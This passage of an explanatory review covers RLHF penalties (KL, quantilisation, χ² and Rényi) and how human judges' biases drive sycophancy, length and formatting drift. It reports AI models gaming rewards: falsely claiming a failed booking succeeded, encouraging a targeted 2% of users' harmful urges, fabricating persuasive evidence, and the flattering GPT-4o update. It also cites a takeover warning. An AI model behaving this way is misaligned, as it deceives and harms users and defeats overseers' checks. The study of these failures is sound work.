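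Rudner and colleagues isolated the effect of the cloned policy's variance by changing it while holding the policy's means fixed at values that achieved 60% of the best performance. As the variance shrank, the KL divergence and the gradients exploded, and learning slowed or failed.

Setting a minimum variance doesn't fix this, since the clone still needs to be less certain where it has less data. Ensembles didn't fix it either. On a task where a simulated hand opens a door, policies trained with an ensemble's variance succeeded at most 20% of the time. Policies with the same means but variance from a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data, succeeded nearly every time. The Gaussian process required modest extra computation with 1,000 data points, taking 16 seconds instead of 12 for a round of training on a running task, but with 15,000 points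 a round took 47 seconds.

Rudner and colleagues didn't test language models, and no existing Gaussian process can write essays. But a language model can have a similar problem if cloning leaves it overconfident. When the reference model gives the right next token a probability of one in a million, a policy that always chooses it has a KL divergence of 13.8 nats from the reference at that step. Changing β can't correct both kinds of error. A weaker penalty lets the policy move away from the clone's mistakes, but also makes it easier to exploit whatever the clone failed to rule out.

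### Limiting how much likelier any answer can become

Other measures of distance can be worse than KL. *Total variation*, for example, limits only how much probability the policy moves. With a limit of 0.1, a policy can take the highest-reward action 10% of the time even if no person ever would. Cohen and colleagues prove that, under such a limit, the best policy makes only reward-maximising actions more likely. KL is safer because it becomes infinite if the policy gives any probability to an action that has zero probability under the reference model.

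Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a stricter limit than KL, called *quantilisation*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantiliser ranks possible actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction, such as 10%, of a base distribution, which could be the actions a person might take. No action is then more than 10 times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so expected harm of any kind is at most 10 times as high. For the top 1%, the factor is 100. No other strategy with the same guarantee achieves higher expected utility.

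In the heavy-tailed example, answers scoring above 1,000 have a probability of one in a billion under the reference model. A policy with a KL of 0.15 can raise this to 1%. A quantiliser that samples from the top 1% can raise it only to one in ten million, even though its KL may be as high as ln 100 ≈ 4.6. Best-of-N has a similar guarantee, since it makes no answer more than N times as likely.

A quantiliser rarely picks the very best actions unless the base distribution often produces them. The guarantee also weakens when the agent chooses repeatedly. Suppose a person has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing an accident at each step. Over 100 steps, the chance of at least one accident is about 10%. A quantiliser that picks from the top 10% at every step could raise the chance per step to one in 100, and the chance over 100 steps to 63%. If the base distribution comes from an imitator that overestimates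 how often people do something harmful, the quantiliser multiplies that error too.

### Chi-squared penalties

A penalty can also discourage large increases without setting a fixed limit. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence is the average of π(y)/π_ref(y) over the policy's answers, minus 1. It uses the ratio itself, while KL uses the logarithm of the ratio, so it penalizes making a rare answer common much more heavily. In the first row of the heavy-tailed table, the KL is 0.15 but the χ² divergence is about 100,000.

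Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that χ² is the right measure because it indicates how far the reward model can be trusted. The reward model's average error on the policy's answers is at most √(1 + χ²) times its root-mean-square error on the reference model's answers, and KL gives no comparable guarantee.

Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO. The implicit reward β ln(π/π_ref) becomes

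β × ( π/π_ref + ln(π/π_ref) ).

The first term comes from the χ² penalty. The second is the usual KL term, kept so that the policy can still be converted into a reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, the best policy under this penalty makes no answer more than 11 times as likely as it is under the imitation model. With KL alone, the limit is e¹⁰, or about 22,000 times.

Huang and colleagues give an example in which this matters. The reference model gives a safe answer half the time, and its true reward is 0.5. Two rare answers each have a probability of 0.5%. One is excellent, with a reward of 1, and the other is worthless, but neither appears in the comparisons and the reward model confuses them. All remaining answers are also worthless. At β = 0.1, the best policies for this mistaken reward are:

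| | Safe answer | Overrated answer | All others | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 0.5% | 49.5% | 0.26 |
| KL penalty | 40.2% | 59.6% | 0.3% | 0.20 |
| KL and χ² penalties | 93.4% | 2.9% | 3.7% | 0.47 |

The KL-penalised policy ends up worse than the reference model. Increasing β helps, but the policy's true value never rises above 0.42. Liu and colleagues proposed adding an SFT loss to DPO as a remedy. Huang and colleagues show that this also fails on a version of this example, because the method's guarantee requires convexity, a mathematical condition that language models don't meet.

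χPO has its own guarantee that the learned policy will be nearly as good as any policy the data cover well, whereas DPO needs data that cover bad policies too. But the guarantee assumes that the network can represent the best policy and that judges follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the bound grows exponentially with the range of rewards. Huang and colleagues also prove that no method can have such a guarantee for preferences in general, which may form cycles.

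They compared χPO with DPO by training a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts, with GPT-4o as the judge:

| β | Passes over the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At DPO's usual settings (first row), the difference is within the margin of error. χPO loses much less performance when the penalty is weak or training runs too long, so it mainly helps developers who can't tune these settings or tell when to stop. Part of the difference arises because χPO adds a second penalty at the same β, which makes the overall penalty stronger.

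Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, tested a related family of penalties, the Rényi divergences. The order-2 version is ln(1 + χ²), and higher orders penalize large increases even more heavily. They too found that ordinary reward models appeared light-tailed, so they created heavy tails by raising the scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping their signs. The gold reward rose and then collapsed with a KL penalty, but rose and levelled off with Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10.

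In a second experiment, they trained a policy to attack a reward model by feeding it raw token sequences, which can earn high scores even when they are nonsense. The scores then had heavier tails without anyone altering them. With the KL penalty, the gold reward again rose and then fell, which did not happen with the Rényi penalties. This is better evidence that the problem can arise in practice, although few developers would let a policy bypass ordinary text. A second reward model supplied the gold scores in both experiments. The penalty weight was also the same throughout, and a Rényi divergence of order 2 or more is never smaller than the KL divergence, so some of the benefit may again come from a stronger penalty.

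### Imitators that ask for help

Neither quantilisation nor a χ² penalty corrects the imitator's own mistakes about people. Cohen and colleagues propose using a different imitator, which keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models assigns it. Suppose one model expects action A 90% of the time and B 10%, while another expects A 60% and B 40%. The imitator then takes A with probability 60% and B with probability 10%. The remaining 30% of the time, it asks the person what to do.

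If the set includes a correct model of the person, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. A policy's KL from the imitator is then at least as large as its KL from the person, so keeping the policy close to the imitator also keeps it close to the person. The policy will also never take an action that the person would never take.

Requests for help become rarer over time, but perhaps slowly. Cohen and colleagues cite a proof that the cubes of the request probabilities have a finite sum. A probability that falls as 1/t^0.4 meets this condition and would lead to about 420 requests in the first 10,000 steps and 6,600 in the first million. The method also limits how far an agent can improve on people, since it blocks good actions that no person would take.

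Nobody knows how to build such an imitator for a language model. An ensemble of networks could stand in for the set of plausible models, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on one where mistakes could be catastrophic without a strong argument that it covers every relevant possibility. Rudner and colleagues' results give a reason for caution, because their ensembles underestimated uncertainty away from the demonstrations, where an agent most needs to ask for help.

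## Errors that come from the human judges

A KL or χ² penalty limits the harm from a reward model that predicts people's preferences badly. But even a reward model that predicts its judges perfectly can train the policy to do the wrong thing, because people sometimes approve of answers that are false or bad for them. More comparisons from the same judges don't help, since they only make the reward model better at predicting the judges' mistakes.

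The main example is *sycophancy*, in which a model agrees with a user's mistaken belief, or flatters and reassures the user, when a good adviser would object. Judges can encourage this without meaning to, either because they share the user's mistake or because they recognize it but find the agreeable answer kinder.

### When training increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when RLHF makes a model agree more often with false beliefs. (They write β for the inverse of the penalty weight.) Let A(y) be 1 if an answer y agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. By the formula for π\*, the best policy's agreement rate is the reference model's average of A × e^(r/β) divided by Z, the average of e^(r/β). Subtracting the original agreement rate leaves

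change in agreement = Cov(A, e^(r/β)) / Z,

where the covariance is over the reference model's answers. If the reference model agrees with probability p, this equals

p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) among agreeing answers and m₀ is the average among corrections. When β is large, e^(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β and Z is close to 1, so the change is roughly p(1 − p)/β times the difference in mean reward between the two groups. Under weak optimisation, then, agreement rises if agreeing answers have the higher mean reward.

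Suppose a user says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the reference model agrees 30% of the time. In case 1, every agreeing answer scores 0.5 more than every correction. In case 2, corrections score 1 and most agreeing answers score 0, but one agreeing answer in ten also compliments the user's knowledge and scores 3.

| β | Agreement, case 1 | Agreement, case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 30% | 30% |
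| 10 | 31% | 29% |
| 2 | 35% | 26% |
| 1 | 41% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 71% |

In case 2, agreeing answers have a mean reward of 0.3 and corrections have a mean reward of 1, so weak optimisation reduces agreement. Stronger optimisation favours the few flattering answers, and agreement more than doubles. A developer who compared only the mean rewards would not expect this increase.

Shapira and colleagues note that the factor p(1 − p) protects a model that almost never agrees with the false belief. This is true only under weak optimisation, such as case 1 at β = 1, where a reference model that agreed 1% of the time would end up agreeing 1.6% of the time. Under stronger optimisation, at β = 0.1, the odds of agreement would grow by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, and the rate would reach 60%.

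### From the judges' choices to the reward

Shapira and colleagues measure judges' bias using pairs of answers, one that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. They average the log-odds that judges prefer the agreeing answer. If judges follow the Bradley–Terry model, this average equals the gap in mean reward between agreeing answers and corrections. Balancing a dataset politically doesn't remove the bias, because judges may reward agreement with conservative and progressive users alike.

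The average log-odds and a simple count of wins can favour different answers. Suppose judges prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in 90% of these pairs, but in the other 10% the agreeing answer is so bad that they prefer the correction 99% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, yet the average log-odds are −0.09, so weak optimisation would make the model slightly less agreeable. If the judges don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, the average still predicts the direction of this change as long as it is large compared with the reward model's errors on these pairs.

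Shapira and colleagues cite a finding by Sharma and colleagues that people tend to prefer answers that match the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. They also conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt judges the answers, because that person is more likely to share a mistaken belief expressed in it.

Researchers tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions where the user either suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers under instructions to endorse the user's mistake and 64 under instructions to correct it. Public reward models gave the endorsing answers a higher mean score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. On those prompts, best-of-N sampling from another model increased agreement as N grew, and on the rest it reduced agreement.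 Both changes were in the direction the theory predicts. Since the reward models favoured correction on most prompts, RLHF could in principle have reduced sycophancy overall, but a model trained with PPO was more sycophantic across the full set than its SFT counterpart.

Their proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief:

λ = β ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative.

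This returns the agreement rate to the reference model's level whenever training would have raised it. Shapira and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is the closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF policy among all policies that don't increase agreement. In case 1, λ is 0.5 at every β. In case 2, it is zero at β = 2 and 0.86 at β = 0.5.

The penalty controls how often the model agrees with the user, but not whether it flatters the user when it agrees. In case 2 at β = 0.5, the corrected policy agrees 30% of the time, as it did before training, but the share of its agreeing answers that flatter the user rises from 10% to 98%. The penalty also requires a program that can tell when a user's belief is false and when an answer endorses it, and training may teach the policy to exploit that program's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with the penalty, though they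 cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N.

### What preference training adds to imitation

If demonstrators agree with a user's false belief in 20% of the demonstrations, SFT teaches the model to do so about 20% of the time. RLHF can turn a much slighter preference among judges into a large change in the model's behavior. Suppose judges pick an agreeing answer over a correction 55% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.2. At β = 0.1, RLHF multiplies the odds of agreement by e², or 7.4, and raises the rate from 20% to 65%. If judges instead pick the correction 55% of the time, the rate falls to 3%. RLHF can therefore do far more good or harm than SFT, depending on which answer the judges pick more often.

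Measurements of real models also show changes in both directions. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 checkpoints from the training of 30 open models. They gave each checkpoint a short moral scenario and a prewritten verdict presented as the model's own, followed by a user message that disagreed with it. They measured how much more often the model dropped the verdict after disagreement than after a neutral remark.

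Most models were already sycophantic before SFT or preference training. OLMo-3 7B's sycophancy score rose from 0.24 to 0.59 when its developers added instruction data late in pretraining. SFT raised Apertus 8B's score from 0.10 to 0.27, and later training raised it only to 0.30. The score typically rose or fell by about 0.11 between the pretrained model and the released one. So sycophancy often begins before preference training, and a penalty that keeps a model close to its SFT version may preserve much of it.

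Preference training had a clearer effect on which questions a model yielded on. Huang and Cai first predicted which questions Tülu-3 8B would yield on from how it answered without pressure. Adding its behaviour after preference training to the prediction removed 85% of the remaining error, while adding the behaviour of a sibling model, trained differently from the same base, removed 19%. Two models with the same average score can therefore yield on different questions. Huang and Cai counted any change of verdict under pressure, including changes from wrong to right, so their study measures yielding in general and does not directly test Shapira and colleagues' theory.

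### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sycophancy became a public problem in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April to limit the harm, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

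OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals with different weights. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included newer data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably made the shift toward sycophancy larger.

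Changing the weights on the reward signals can reverse which behaviour the total favours, because the mean reward gap for a weighted sum of signals is the weighted sum of their gaps. Suppose the main signal favours corrections by 0.4 and the thumbs signal favours agreement by 0.6. With 70% of the weight on the main signal and 30% on the thumbs signal, the total favours corrections by 0.10. With 50% on each, it favours agreement by 0.10, so weak optimisation now pushes the model towards agreement even though neither signal has changed.

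OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead because of the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision and said that problems with a model's behaviour would block future releases. The review shows why user approval is a poor final check on a model trained to win it. OpenAI's explanation of the cause is weaker than its account of the review, because it was an early assessment and OpenAI gave no experiment that separated the effects of the different changes.

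### When users' reactions are the reward

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, using language models to play the users. In one task, users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool failed. The users couldn't see the failure and gave bad ratings when the model reported it, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

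In another task, a chatbot acted as a therapist for users who described harmful urges, such as a temptation to take drugs. Most users rewarded sensible advice, but 2% rewarded encouragement. The model learned to identify this 2% from background information and encouraged their plans, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

Safety measures helped only partly. Mixing in safety data, even when it made up 75% of the training set, improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the policy from lying, but it began talking users out of booking, which was harder to detect. Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often did not change after the original training.

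The simulated users were designed to be exploitable, so the experiments don't show how many real people would reward such behaviour. Paid judges are harder to target, because the policy usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, tested what a model learns when it can't see which users want validation. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the reactions of simulated users and varied the share who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The model then replied to 1,000 Reddit posts whose writers asked if they were in the wrong. Reddit readers had judged half of them to be at fault.

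Before training, the model sided with 34% of the at-fault writers. That share rose by 3 to 4 points for each extra 10 percentage points of validation-seekers in training, and didn't change when training included none. The model could still tell the two groups of writers apart as well as before, but it sided more readily with both. Asking the model to be honest gave no measurable protection, as the share rose by 11 points among at-fault writers who asked and by 13 among those who didn't.

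When the researchers told the model each user's wishes during training, the results were closer to those of Williams and colleagues. The model sided with at least 96% of writers who asked for validation, regardless of fault, and became stricter with the rest. A model that isn't told what each user wants can only learn to please the average user, so people who want candour receive some of the flattery meant for others. Standard sycophancy tests again missed most of the change. Zhang and colleagues also checked six publicly released models trained for empathy. Five of them sided more often than their base models with at-fault writers who had asked for honesty. This is weaker evidence than the controlled experiment because these models differ from their bases in several ways. The experiment was also limited, since it used one main model and one kind of simulated user.

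### Answers that convince without being correct

A judge with little time may approve a wrong answer because it is well argued. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training exploits this. They had people judge answers to questions about long passages in three minutes, and computer programs in ten. RLHF raised the share of answers that people approved by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed the share that were correct. People also accepted wrong answers more often:

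| Task | Reward used in training | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Model of people's judgements on this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | Model of general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

When answering questions, the trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their programs were harder to read, and incorrect programs could still pass every test the judges wrote.

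However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found serious problems with the training setup, which they report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The program cut the passages so short that about 87% of the questions became impossible to answer. The reward model received only the question, the two options and the policy's argument, without any of the passage. It couldn't reward correctness, and the policy could rarely work out the correct answer, so almost the only way for the policy to score higher was to learn to sound persuasive. The program also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

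Chandna and colleagues reran one of the two question-answering setups with complete passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, whereas in the original setup it had fallen slightly as the reward rose. When they shortened the passages again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose. So the missing text explains why the policy learned so little, but the older model or the prompting must have contributed to the original fall in accuracy.

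They did not repeat the human study or the programming experiment. The table remains good evidence that people can become worse at spotting errors when a policy trains on a reward that can't check its answers, but it is little evidence of how often this happens in ordinary RLHF. This fits Wen and colleagues' own comparison, in which models they trained directly on correctness became more accurate and misled people far less often.

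Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, argues that judges should say what is wrong with an answer instead of which answer is better, because choosing the better answer invites them to reward answers that agree with them. This could help when a judge notices an error but forgives it. But a judge who misses a fabricated quotation won't list it as a fault. Giving judges more time, the full source or a way to run any code in the answer addresses missed errors more directly.

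Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper on learning from comparisons, thinks the same kind of failure could become catastrophic. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in "'Sock puppets'". He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan took a different view the same month in "The missing quadrant in responses to AI". They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change, and they want institutions to become more resilient. The experiments above support Christiano's premise that a policy will game a grader who can't check its work. But those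 experiments used small models and narrow tasks, so they can't show whether the result would be a takeover or a series of failures that institutions have time to correct.

### Length, formatting and variety

Judges don't have to be wrong about any fact to distort a policy. Suppose that when two answers are equally good but one is 100 words longer, they pick the longer one 55% of the time. The learned reward is then 0.002 per extra word. If the reference model's answers have normally distributed lengths, with a mean of 200 words and a standard deviation of 50, the mean length under π\* is

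200 + 50² × 0.002/β.

This is 250 words at β = 0.1 and 300 at β = 0.05. The judges' preference is barely noticeable in any one comparison, but it applies to every prompt. Wen and colleagues cite an earlier case in which a model trained on votes from the question-and-answer site StackExchange wrote longer but worse answers.

Formatting can have the same effect. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, studied policies whose average answer contained about 16 headers or bold phrases and 15 list markers. They deleted this formatting from 18,537 answers without changing the words. Removing the headers and bold type lowered the reward by 0.17 standard deviations and removing the list markers lowered it by 0.03, but removing both lowered it by 0.49. One kind of formatting can apparently substitute for the other in earning reward,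 so testing them one at a time understates the effect of formatting on the reward.

A taste for familiar text would reduce variety more generally. Suppose judges slightly prefer phrasing and ideas they have met many times before, and that the reference model's probabilities are a fair measure of familiarity. The learned reward is then an answer's quality q(y) plus α ln π_ref(y), where α is the strength of the taste. Substituting this into the formula for π\* gives

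π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × e^(q(y)/β).

If two answers are equally good but one is 60 times as common as the other, judges with an α of 0.1 pick the common one 60% of the time. This preference for common answers raises the ratio from 60 to 1, where RLHF would otherwise leave it, to 90 to 1 at β = 1 and 3,600 to 1 at β = 0.1. If the answers are jokes or opening lines for a story, users will practically never see the rarer one.

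The judges' preference for familiar answers adds to the loss of variety that comes from a weak penalty or from a network that can't match its target. Better optimisation won't fix it, because the narrow distribution is now the target. The problem is worse with best-of-N, which picks the familiar answer whenever the sample also contains an equally good unfamiliar one, however slight the judges' preference. SFT would keep roughly the mixture in the demonstrations. To measure the preference in a particular dataset, a developer can take pairs of answers that experts rate equally good and check how often judges chose the one with the higher reference probability.

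### Checking a reward model before training

A developer can look for these biases before starting reinforcement learning. The simplest check is to sample several answers to each prompt from the current policy, group them by an attribute such as agreement or length, and compare the groups' mean rewards within each prompt. Reading the highest-scoring answers also helps, since a few of them can reverse the effect under strong optimisation, as in case 2.

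Wang and colleagues extend this check to forecast what will happen when a developer edits or replaces a reward model. For any measurable feature of an answer, such as its length, the forecast is

change in the feature's average ≈ κ × Cov(feature, new reward − old reward),

with the covariance calculated within each prompt and then averaged over prompts. The constant κ reflects how far training goes. It would be 1/β, or 200 in their main runs, if the policy reached π\*, but the values they fitted after 200 training steps were between 41 and 49. Real training therefore moved the policy only about a quarter as far as the formula for π\* implies.

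To test the forecast, they built eight reward models that valued headers, lists, closing summaries or lists of resources more or less than the original did. They wrote down their forecasts, then trained six versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on each reward model. The main analysis left out two reward models because they made answers run to the length limit. For the other six, the forecast got the direction of change right in all 20 cases where every version of the policy changed in the same direction, and it explained 82% of the total change in headers, lists and length. Forecasts based on deleting features, as in the formatting experiment above, explained only 50%. They missed almost all of the change in length, because a reward model that favours headers also tends to favour the long answers that contain them. On three ordinary reward-model upgrades, the covariance forecast explained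 66% of the change, with κ fixed in advance.

Forecasting quality was harder. Wang and colleagues used two stronger reward models as the gold reward, and applied the same formula to the gap between proxy and gold. Early in training, the forecast ranked the edits almost perfectly by their effect on this gap (rank correlation 0.94), but by the end the actual ranking had largely reversed (correlation with the forecast −0.77). A short trial run would have misled a developer in the same way. The reversal didn't occur with the three upgrades. It seemed to come from edits that made headers less valuable, after which the policy moved unusually far from its starting point. Recalculating the covariance partway through training can show that the incentives have changed, but so far nobody can forecast that change from the start.

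The forecast needs only samples and scores, so it takes far less compute than a training run. But a gold reward model trained on ratings from similar judges may share their bias towards agreement, length or familiar phrasing, and the covariance would then not reveal the problem. To find a shared bias, a developer needs some responses whose quality doesn't depend on a quick human judgement, such as replies to factual questions with known answers or programs with thorough tests. The developer can then use the measured quality of those responses in place of the gold reward in the same formula.
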